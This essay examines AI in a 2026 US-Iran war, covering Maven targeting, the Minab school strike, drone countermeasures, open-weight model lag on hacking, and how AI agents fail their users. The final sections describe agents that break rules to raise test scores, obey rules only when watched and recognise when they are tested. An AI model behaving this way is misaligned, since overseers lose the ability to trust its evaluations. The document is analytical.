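Reports on the Strait of Hormuz seem to contradict each other because they count different things. Many tankers cross at night with their location transmitters switched off, so public ship trackers miss them. UK Maritime Trade Operations, a British office that monitors threats to shipping, includes crossings reported by the US military in its count but says it cannot verify them. *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026) gives that count. The lowest figure comes from a tracker cited in *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* (International Business Times). The figures for oil and fuel come from tanker data in *Gulf oil exports edge down in November* (Ghaddar and Adomaitis).

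| Measure, November 2026 | Level | Share of the pre-war level | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossings visible to public trackers | 5.4 a day | about 6% | International Business Times |
| All reported crossings, including those the US reports | 308 in a week | about 35% | Schuler |
| Exports of refined fuel from the Gulf | 4 million barrels a day | about 67% | Ghaddar and Adomaitis |
| Exports of crude oil from the Gulf | 14.4 million barrels a day | 88% | Ghaddar and Adomaitis |

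Oil exports have recovered much more than traffic. Daily Sabah's *Hormuz workarounds keep Mideast oil flowing, but risks mount*, which uses a slightly lower estimate of crude exports, says about two-thirds of the oil leaves on tankers through a US-protected shipping lane, and the rest goes by pipeline to ports outside the strait. The sea route is expensive and dangerous. Freight to Asia has cost as much as $37 a barrel, more than five times the pre-war price. The International Maritime Organization has confirmed 147 incidents of damage to ships and 26 deaths since the war began. October and November were the worst months for attacks.

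Iran is under heavy pressure too. Its consumer prices rose by 85.8 per cent in a year. At the start of the war it had 136 million barrels of oil stored outside the region, mostly on tankers in Asia. It sold this oil to China while the blockade stopped new exports. The reserve has run out, and Daily Sabah expects Iran's oil revenue to fall to zero as soon as mid-December. Hamidreza Azizi of the International Crisis Group says that the recovery in Gulf exports has weakened Iran's leverage. A senior American official claims in Republic World's *Iran Warns 'Any Point Used to Attack Will Be Legitimate Targets'* that the United States controls the strait and that Trump "holds all the cards".

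But Iran has not conceded, and it may expect American politics to help it. Trump's party lost control of Congress in the November elections, partly because the war was unpopular. Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, which favours military restraint, told AFP that Iran will probably wait to see whether the new Congress cuts off money for the war before trying to break the blockade. This is close to what Mack predicted about wars in which the weaker side has more at stake.

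If Iran gives way in 2027, it will be hard to say how much AI contributed. The blockade is now the main source of pressure, and navies blockaded ports for centuries before targeting software existed. AI may still have helped indirectly, because the bombing probably made the blockade easier by sinking much of Iran's navy, and Maven may have made the bombing more effective.

### Why so much destruction brought so little

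Bremer and Grieco argue that the United States was fighting two air wars at once and lost the more important one. It won the war of destruction high above Iran, which it measured in targets hit. Iran responded with a war of disruption at low altitude around the strait. Iran could win that war without defeating American aircraft, by making the passage so dangerous that insurers and shipowners stayed away and then waiting until the economic damage became politically unbearable.

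Iran's main weapon for this was the Shahed, a slow drone that costs tens of thousands of dollars. It is easy to shoot down, but the missiles used to do so often cost millions. Iranian drones and missiles also threatened the American bases nearest to Iran, so the United States moved many of its ships and aircraft farther away, to the Arabian Sea, Israel and Jordan. From there it could still bomb targets all over Iran. But a drone from the Iranian coast can reach a tanker within minutes, and stopping it requires forces that stay close to the strait.

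Bremer and Grieco say more bombing would not have helped, and the same reasoning applies to faster targeting. Maven made the United States better at a contest it was already winning. It might have helped find launch sites near the strait, but Iran could keep firing because its drones are small, easy to hide and quick to launch.

Bremer and Grieco wrote in the summer, while the two governments were still negotiating the interim deal. Some later events support their view. They cited intelligence assessments that Iran could endure the blockade for at least 90 to 120 days. By December the blockade had been in force for about 200 days, not counting the month it was suspended, and Iran was still attacking ships. But the United States has kept much of the oil moving through the protected shipping lane, at a high price. Their conclusion that the United States "lost the one that mattered most" may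 still prove right, but they reached it early.

Boot, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, puts more of the blame on strategy. He thinks American leaders went to war, as they had in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, without working out how force would produce the political outcome they wanted. He quotes James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary: "Targetry never makes up for a lack of strategy."

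Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, makes a related criticism in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). He says the military uses targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that these systems do not assess whether more strikes lead to victory. He thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Hegseth's January memo, which includes measures of speed and usage, fits this description.

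If Feldstein is right, targeting software could harm a state's chances of success even when it works well, because leaders impressed by the number of targets destroyed might start or continue a war they should avoid. But he offers no evidence of what American leaders would have decided without the software. Governments were overconfident about air power long before AI, as in the bombing of North Vietnam.

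These explanations have different implications for the amplification claim. Ferguson blames forces built around older weapons. Bremer and Grieco also want different equipment, such as aircraft that can circle at low altitude for long periods and large numbers of cheap interceptors, though they think the deeper problem was a failure to plan for disruption. If they are right about the equipment, the Pentagon bought the wrong technology for this war, and the right technology might have brought a better result. Boot also recommends more cheap drones, but his main argument implies that no weapon can make up for the lack of a political plan.

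Which of them is right depends on what the United States wanted. An armed force can keep a shipping lane open by itself if it has enough suitable weapons nearby, and the partial recovery of oil exports suggests that the United States could have done this sooner with better preparation. The uranium is a harder problem, and different drones would have helped much less with it, because the United States would have to find and seize it or persuade Iran's government to give it up.

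One war is not enough to determine how much each cause mattered. Iran is beside one of the most important shipping routes in the world, and it had spent years supplying drones to Russia and to allied groups that attacked ships in the Red Sea. A country without those advantages might have conceded quickly after 13,000 strikes. Without Maven, the United States might have hit fewer targets and left Iran better able to close the strait, or Iran might have closed it just as it did. The war does show that a state can use advanced AI targeting, cause enormous destruction, and still not have the concessions it wanted nine months later. That is enough to reject the idea that capability reliably brings political results, but not enough to estimate how often it fails to do so.

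### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Some counts are higher, including Klare's of more than 170. Trump suggested that Iran was to blame, but Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have.

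The Pentagon opened an investigation in March. By late September it was nearly complete, but the Pentagon had not released its findings. The most detailed account comes from officials involved in the investigation, who spoke to reporters anonymously and described a series of smaller failures.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. At least one American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the school as a military site.

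Before the war, the site went into Maven as a possible target with this old label, and it ended up among the recommended targets for the first day. The order for an overwhelming opening attack left little time to check the list. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams reviewed the school. Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90 per cent, and the team at Central Command, which ran the attack, had gone from ten people to one.

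The error therefore began with people and databases, years before Maven processed the site. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. But the officials who spoke in September said that some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Their reliance resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends without enough checking. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software.

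Palantir and the officials could both be right. If Maven had no function for detecting stale intelligence, missing it was not a malfunction. But if people skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it, using Maven still contributed to the strike. A full explanation would have to include what officers had learned or assumed about the system.

The published accounts do not show how highly Maven ranked the school or why, whether Claude helped process it, or how long any officer spent looking at it. A slower process might also have missed the mistake, since the wrong label had gone uncorrected for years. The officials were unsure whether even a review by the civilian-protection staff would have raised doubts about the site.

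Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function has already caught some anomalies. If that is true, software might have prevented the strike. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. Automatic checks and human judgment can work together, but a new automatic check could make officers more willing to skip their own.

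In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, because American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

### Faster targeting and the number of mistakes

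Even if AI makes no individual decision worse, it can lead to more mistakes by making more strikes possible. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of strikes hit the wrong target. An army that carries out 100 strikes in a day would make 2 mistakes, and if better software let it carry out 1,000, it would make 20. To keep the number at 2, it would have to reduce its error rate to 0.2 per cent. At the same 2 per cent rate, 13,000 strikes would include 260 mistakes.

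The error rate may also change with the pace. Suppose that 4 per cent of proposed targets are wrong and that careful reviewers catch half of them, which gives the 2 per cent above. If hurried reviewers catch only a quarter, 3 per cent of the strikes are mistakes, or 30 in 1,000, and the army makes 15 times as many mistakes with ten times as many strikes. If better automatic checks instead reduced the rate from 2 to 1 per cent, 1,000 strikes would include 10 mistakes, still five times as many as the slower army made.

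Speed raises the total number of mistakes in a war only if it leads to more strikes, less careful ones, or less time to learn from mistakes. An army that hits 13,000 targets at a constant error rate of 2 per cent will make 260 mistakes, whether it takes two weeks or four months. But suppose the army discovers the cause of many of its mistakes after a week and halves its error rate from then on. At 100 strikes a day, it makes 14 mistakes in the first week and 123 in the remaining 12,300 strikes, a total of 137. At 1,000 strikes a day, it makes 140 in the first week and 60 afterwards, a total of 200.

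A slower campaign would have given Iran more time to move its launchers and to fire at bases and ships, and some of those attacks would have killed people too. An army deciding how fast to choose its targets therefore needs to know how many deaths the extra speed prevents, as well as how many it causes through mistaken strikes. The deaths prevented are even harder to measure.

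## How a technological advantage is copied, countered or turned into a weakness

A technological lead like the American one over Iran is worth racing for only if it lasts long enough to matter. An opponent can end it by copying or countering the technology. The technology can also become a weakness if its owner can no longer fight without it.

### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that copying a rival's weapons has become much harder as weapons have become more complex. Scholars of international relations have generally assumed that rising states can catch up cheaply by copying technology the leader paid to develop. Before the First World War, Germany needed only a few years to build a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought. A century later, China struggled to match American stealth fighters, even though foreign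 trade, investment and cyber-espionage gave it much better access to its rival's technology than Germany had.

A modern fighter has hundreds of thousands of components, and a tiny flaw in one of them can bring it down. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Mauro Gilli listed some of these flaws, such as impurities in a turbine blade or too much chloroform in the water used to rinse a weld. Engineers learn to avoid them over decades. Much of what they know is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. Writing in War on the Rocks, the Gillis quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Stolen designs therefore leave out much of what a copier needs.

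Complexity seems to protect a technological lead for years or decades, but not permanently. China has worked on fighter engines since the 1980s. By 2019 it had spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, but Mauro Gilli said its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. China has since put large numbers of J-20 stealth fighters with Chinese engines into service.

The difficulty of copying a weapon is only one barrier to its spread. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) points out that export controls and patents also slow it, and that governments would not need treaties against proliferation if the technology were hard enough to copy. States can also buy weapons they cannot build, as Menelik II of Ethiopia did before the Battle of Adwa.

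### How quickly simple drones spread

The Gillis' reasoning implies that simple weapons should spread quickly. A small attack drone has few parts, most of them commercial, and if a flaw makes it fail, its owner loses a cheap machine rather than a pilot and a fighter jet. Russia uses Iran's Shahed drone against Ukraine, and American forces have a copy of an Iranian design made by SpektreWorks.

Criminals also use drones. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite a count showing that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. People linked to the cartels have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn how to fly drones, though the attacks were already increasing before those reports. Kempkey and colleagues say that such groups have so far gained human skill from wars, but not knowledge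 of AI.

Drones have spread more widely than Mauro Gilli expected. In 2019 he told Gady that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away". He said that drones were vulnerable to basic countermeasures and that most countries lacked the communications and other support needed to use them. He was wrong about the spread largely because the small drones that became common needed much less support than the large American ones. The jamming in Ukraine has shown that he was right about countermeasures.

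### The lag of open-weight models

AI models are hard to make but easy to copy. Training a leading language model takes enormous computing power and, like building a jet engine, a lot of tacit skill. But the finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run it without knowing how to make another. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models. Other companies, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A capability therefore stays exclusive for roughly as long as the best open-weight models take to match the best private ones.

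In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. It measured the lag with an index that combines many tests, on which the gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models at hacking. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did as well on 70 short tasks as closed models from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model from the previous November. A long attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with the closed model. Nobody was defending the simulated networks,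 so the results are weak evidence of how either model would do against an alert opponent.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The table compares these results with others from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

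| Measurement | Published | Lag of the leading open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months (6–10 for most of 2025) |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, test scores | December 2026 | about 3 months |

These figures come from different tests, so they do not form a trend. They may also be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the real gap is almost twice as large as the public ones show. On that estimate, a four-month gap on a public test would really be nearly eight months. But private testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting may make those models look worse than they are. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged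 that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

The lag could grow because the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. American companies have also made it harder to train a new model on the output of theirs, a practice called distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate that these measures could put Chinese models up to nine months behind.

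### When a lead of a few months matters

A lead of a few months can be long enough to fight a war. The main American bombing campaign against Iran lasted 38 days, less than a third of a four-month lead. The leader can also keep renewing its advantage, because it will usually have a better model by the time its rivals copy its last one.

But a model is of no military use until an armed force has adopted it. Suppose a state gets a new model four months before its rival but takes 12 months to put it into service, while the rival takes six. The rival will be using the same capability after 10 months, two months before the leader. If the leader met Hegseth's target of 30 days, it would instead be nine months ahead. In this example, faster adoption gains the leader about 11 months, much more than its original four-month lead.

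A lead also matters less for tasks that an older model already does well enough. If last year's software can recognise a tank nearly every time, this year's adds little. A lead matters more in direct contests, such as finding flaws in computer systems before the enemy fixes them. AISI treats the lag between the best closed models and downloadable ones as preparation time. Defenders with access to the closed models can use it to find and repair weaknesses before hackers can download a model that is equally good.

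Defenders do not always use that time well. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw is, so even a model months behind the best can exploit it if updates are slow.

Open models also help defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards on American models blocked its requests. But Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Nobody can take back a published model, so a leader must then rely on having something better.

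### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

An opponent who cannot copy a weapon may still be able to stop it from working. Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers by satellite signals. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that about 70 per cent of these shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them. He said that only 6 per cent did six weeks later, because Russia had adapted its jamming.

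Russia and Ukraine have repeatedly adapted their small drones to each other's countermeasures. Both armies use large numbers of attack drones that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Jammers can drown out the radio link, so pilots switch to other frequencies, and the enemy then builds jammers for those. From 2024 Russia, and later Ukraine, also used drones that unwind a long fibre-optic cable behind them. Radio jammers cannot affect the cable, but it adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag.

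AI offers another way round jamming. The pilot chooses a target, and software steers the drone over the last stretch, where the radio link is most likely to fail. Steckler cites an estimate that this raises the drones' success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If each drone costs $1,000, an increase from 15 to 75 per cent cuts the cost per successful drone from about $6,700 to about $1,300. Even if the new equipment doubled the price of a drone, that cost would be only about $2,700.

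The estimate may exaggerate the improvement, because the starting point may have been higher than 10–20 per cent. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, reported in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, which means 20 to 40 per cent reached them.

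Defenders have also adapted by hanging nets over roads, attacking drone pilots, and flying cheap interceptor drones into incoming ones. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on an internet forum, predicts that self-guiding drones will make jamming unreliable and force defenders to shoot drones down inefficiently. Cheap interceptors make that inefficiency less certain.

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, has a mathematical model of this process. He wrote it about cyber-attacks, but the logic also fits jamming. Suppose an attack would succeed half the time if neither side used AI. In a simplified version of his formula, the chance of success is then

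h ÷ (h + 1 + δd)

Here h is the attacker's strength, which is 1 without AI, d is how much AI the defender uses, and δ is how well each unit of that defence works. In an invented example, the defender uses 4 units that each work fully (δ = 1), and the attacker's chance of success falls from 50 to 17 per cent. The attacker then adopts AI, which raises its strength to 1.5 and helps it get round the defences, so that δ falls to 0.25. Its chance of success rises to 43 per cent. If δ had stayed at 1, it would have risen only to 23 per cent, so most of the increase comes from the attacker's adaptation to these particular defences.

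The defender still gains something from its investment, because without AI defences the attacker would succeed 60 per cent of the time. Countering a technology can take away most of its benefit without making it useless, so a buyer who expects the first month's results to last will pay too much for it.

### Biddle's argument that the change was gradual

In *Back in the Trenches* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), Biddle applied his theory to Ukraine and argued that drones, precise missiles and satellite communications had changed the fighting gradually rather than revolutionised it. Heavy tank losses did not show that the tank was obsolete, since Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had owned at the start of that year and kept using them. Attacks with similar technology also had very different results in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces broke through thin Russian defences near Kharkiv in 2022 but made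 little progress against deep, well-prepared ones in the south in 2023. Biddle concluded that most of the difference still came from how the two sides used their forces.

Drones became much more important after he wrote. Watling and Reynolds estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment by early 2025. By then, soldiers and vehicles were in danger many kilometres behind the front, so armies moved in very small groups and often carried supplies on foot or by ground robot. If the estimate cited in Steckler's 2026 study is even roughly right, AI guidance has since made each drone several times as likely to reach its target. Changes of this size in three years are hard to call gradual.

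But Biddle's main claim, which was about results on the battlefield, held up better. Through 2025, neither side's drones gave it a lasting ability to break through competent defenders. Both armies responded to more lethal weapons by spreading out, hiding and digging in, as his theory predicts. Taking ground remained difficult even though the methods of fighting changed quickly. That difficulty matters more for how long an advantage lasts, because each side matched or blunted most of the other's innovations before the other side could win with them.

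### What it costs to shoot down a drone

A defence that works may still be too expensive to sustain. In late 2023 the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, began firing drones and missiles at ships in the Red Sea. American warships can fire SM-2 missiles at drones. Politico's *A $2M missile vs. a $2,000 drone* (2023) put the price of an SM-2 at $2.1 million and that of a Shahed-136 drone at about $20,000. If one missile destroys one such drone, the defender spends 105 times as much as the attacker. For the cheapest drones in the article, at $2,000 each, the ratio would be more than 1,000 to one.

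These ratios leave out the value of what the missile protects. Suppose a drone has an even chance of hitting a tanker worth $200 million with its cargo, and a hit would destroy a tenth of that value. The expected loss is $10 million (0.5 × 0.1 × $200 million), so firing a $2.1 million missile is worthwhile if it will probably stop the drone. The sailors' lives are a further reason to fire. If the drone were heading for an empty shed worth $100,000, the defender should let it through because the missile costs more than the shed.

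The ratio matters more when the attacks continue. A thousand such drones would cost the attacker $20 million. Stopping them all would cost the defender $2.1 billion and prevent $10 billion of damage. But if the defender had only 400 missiles, 600 drones would get through and cause $6 billion of damage. A rich state may be able to afford enough missiles but not make them fast enough. It also can't use the missiles it fires at drones in another war.

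With cheaper interceptors, the defender can spend less than the attacker. Ukraine's interceptor drones cost a few thousand dollars each. If one costs $5,000 and hits half the time, the defender uses two on average, spending $10,000 to destroy a $20,000 Shahed. These drones are slower than an SM-2 and have a shorter range, so a ship or a city needs many of them in the right places.

Aircraft carriers are also often compared on cost with the missiles that could sink them. In his interview with the Gillis, Gady noted that a long-range anti-ship missile costs at most a little over $1 million, while the newest American carrier costs over $13 billion, so China could buy about 13,000 missiles for the price of one carrier. Mauro Gilli accepted that weapons designed to defeat a ship or aircraft are often much cheaper than their target, but replied that rich states can also make their rivals spend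 heavily, as the United States did when its B-1 bomber led the Soviet Union to spend heavily on air defences. He added that China is building its own carriers, which suggests it does not think missiles are enough.

### Schneider's capability/vulnerability paradox

A state can also create its own weakness by relying on technology that an enemy can disrupt. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, in CNAS's *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), calls this the capability/vulnerability paradox. Digital networks make an armed force much more effective, but they also give its enemies something valuable to attack. The force becomes dependent on these networks when it no longer has the equipment or skills to fight without them.

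One of her examples is the SA-3, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile. The old analogue version has an advertised 50 per cent chance of destroying its target, and a digital upgrade raises this to between 72 and 99 per cent. The upgraded radar is easier to use and can receive target data from elsewhere. But an enemy can attack its software and network connections, and operators who have learned only the automated system may not notice false information or know how to work around it.

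The danger is greatest in a crisis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two forces have these chances of winning a war:

| | Networks working | Networks disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent force | 80% | 30% |
| Force with manual backups | 70% | 60% |

An enemy that disrupts the networks first can improve its chances by 50 percentage points against the dependent force, but by only 10 against the force with backups. The dependent force knows this, so it also has a reason to strike first and destroy whatever the enemy would use against its networks. Schneider argues that even a much stronger state may therefore attack early out of fear.

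If the chance of disruption is p, the dependent force's chance of winning is 80 − 50p per cent, compared with 70 − 10p per cent for the other force. The dependent force is therefore the better choice only when p is below 0.25. Above that, the extra technology makes its user weaker, which is a counterexample to the amplification claim.

Schneider gives oil as an earlier example. Oil-fuelled engines made ships and aircraft far more powerful but also made navies dependent on oil. In 1941 an American oil embargo threatened to immobilise Japan's navy, and this contributed to Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor.

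The evidence for the paradox in cyber operations is weaker. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) describes scholars who have studied real cyber operations and found little sign that they lead to escalation. Cyber-attacks seem to provoke less anger than bombs, and they give governments more room to bargain. However, few of those operations took place just before a major war between advanced states, which is when Schneider expects the pressure to strike first.

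### Data centres, networks and models

AI could increase this kind of dependence. Ferguson expects data centres to control drone fleets. These centres are large, fixed and need a lot of electricity, so an enemy can find them and attack the buildings or their power supply. Schneider argues that networks built around a few central points are more efficient but give an attacker more to gain, because one successful attack affects so much of the network. Her article is about nuclear forces, but the reasoning applies equally to a drone fleet.

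Running the AI model on a chip in each drone would let the drone keep working without the data centre, but models small enough to run on such a chip recognise images less well. An army might accept worse performance in normal conditions in return for drones that still work after an attack on its network.

AI models create a further problem because every copy of a model has the same flaws. If 1,000 drones each fail 5 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, about 50 fail on a given day. If they all run the same model and the enemy finds a pattern of paint that fools it, all 1,000 may fail at once. With an open-weight model, the enemy can download the same file and search for such patterns in private. Using several models would limit the damage but make the fleet harder to maintain.

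A military can also depend on its supplier, as the American military depended on Anthropic when Trump barred the company's products. An open-weight model reduces this dependence because, as AISI notes, its provider cannot change or withdraw it once someone has a copy. But a state that chooses one to protect itself from its supplier may be using a model its enemies can study.

Schneider proposes keeping manual methods and training people to use them, although this leaves less time and money for making the best use of digital systems. When the US Navy tested the network that manages maintenance for the F-35 fighter, Navy hackers got in without anyone noticing. Without paper records or some other backup, a similar attack could ground the whole fleet.

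### Large states and small ones

Ferguson's claim that AI favours major powers is strongest where scale matters. A small state can download an open model, but it still needs computing power to run thousands of copies at once. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, and that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Large states also have more factories to produce weapons in large numbers, which are a big advantage under Lanchester's square law. They may learn faster too. In Bono's model, defenders do best when information from an attack in one place helps them detect attacks elsewhere, which favours large organisations and alliances that share what they learn.

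Small states benefit most from weapons that need only modest AI. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) criticises American policy for assuming that the danger of an AI system depends mainly on how much computing power went into it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set special rules for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and export controls have restricted the most powerful chips. Ukraine's drones use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on small computers roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200, an advanced data-centre chip. The paper also describes a Chinese-origin collection of images for training software to recognise the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. Controls aimed at giant models would not stop anyone from building weapons that use such software.

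Gupta and Reddie are right that the controls miss cheap weapons, but the controls still have some use. Biden's order was meant to address the use of AI for hacking and for making biological or chemical weapons, where large general models matter more. The delays at Chinese companies also suggest that chip restrictions slow down the makers of such models. Gupta and Reddie would rather judge a system by its intended use and by what it can do in tests. That would identify dangerous systems more accurately, but officials can count chips at a border much more easily than they can find a small model on someone's laptop.

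Whether AI favours large or small powers depends on what each side has to do. Iran disrupted a narrow strait with cheap drones, while protecting ships there took far more expensive forces. In a long war between two industrial powers, both would have cheap drones, and the one with more factories, computing power and data would have an advantage. Ferguson may well be right about a war between the United States and China but wrong about one between the United States and a country like Iran.

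## Whether AI weapons and agents do what their users intend

Comparing two states' factories, computing power and data makes sense only if each side's weapons work for the side that owns them, and sometimes they don't. On 25 September 1915, at Loos in northern France, the British army used poison gas for the first time. It released chlorine from more than 5,000 cylinders and relied on the wind to carry it to the German trenches. On part of the front the wind hardly blew, or blew the wrong way. One gas officer refused to open his cylinders, but his division's headquarters ordered him to do it. The gas drifted back and injured about 2,600 British soldiers, seven of whom died. Farther south it reached the Germans and helped a Scottish division capture the village of Loos.

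Automated weapons can also harm their users when human and machine failures combine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and ballistic missiles, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes how the system's automated tracking made an error, its equipment for recognising friendly aircraft failed, and the units operating it habitually relied on its automatic settings.

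In both cases the user may still have been better off with the weapon than without it. The gas helped in the south, and Patriots also shot down Iraqi missiles in 2003. Armies have long accepted that their artillery will sometimes kill their own soldiers. So the premise that technology does what its user intends is not completely true of any weapon. The amplification claim depends on how often a weapon fails its user and how much harm it does before somebody can stop it.

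### When a system chooses its own steps

A shell lands roughly where the gunner aims it and chlorine gas drifts with the wind, but an AI agent chooses its own steps towards the goal it is given. Its user must therefore either rule out all unacceptable steps in advance or trust the agent to avoid them. Such an agent can fail its user in at least four ways.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Possible remedy |
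|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Part of the system does not work as its designers meant it to | A Patriot fails to recognise a friendly aircraft | Testing and repair |
| Badly specified goal | The system follows its instructions, but they leave out something the user cares about | A supply agent with orders to reduce late deliveries cancels the difficult ones | Better instructions |
| Deference | People who should check the machine accept what it recommends | Staff expect Maven to notice old intelligence, as some reportedly did before the Minab strike | Training, and time for review |
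| Misalignment | The system acts on aims that its developers and users did not intend, even when its instructions are clear | An agent breaks a rule it has correctly understood to get a better test score | Different training, and outside limits on what the agent can do |

One accident can involve several of these failures, as when the Patriot shootdowns combined malfunction with deference. Bad specification and misalignment also overlap, because developers specify goals during training as well as in later instructions. The difference still matters because a commander can rewrite a bad order but can't change what a model learned in training.

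Misalignment is also the hardest of the four to detect. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain that developers train many systems by rewarding good results, and that the reward depends on what a system did, not why. For example, two agents might both finish their training tasks within the rules, though one would follow the rules anywhere and the other only where breaking them would mean losing the reward. Both earn the same reward, and nobody can tell them apart until they work somewhere without checks. Testing is of limited help, because advanced models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour. A system can behave this way without being conscious, as long as it steers towards a result.

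### Experiments on deference

Horowitz and Kahn studied deference with an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants judged whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the algorithm or analyst as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was right.

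Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received a suggestion. When the suggestion came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change varied with how much people knew about AI and had used it. It was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, while people with more knowledge also know its limits. People who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent of the time for those who had got every practice round right.

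These results show how much people rely on AI, but are weaker evidence that they rely on it too much, because changing an answer is sensible when the suggestion is right. The effects are also small, since the statistical models explain only about 2 per cent of the variation in who changed their answers. The participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for mistakes.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could work out the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated rates were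 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after allowing for differences in skill and knowledge of AI. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the source of the advice as well tested, but whether the source was a person or a machine made little difference.

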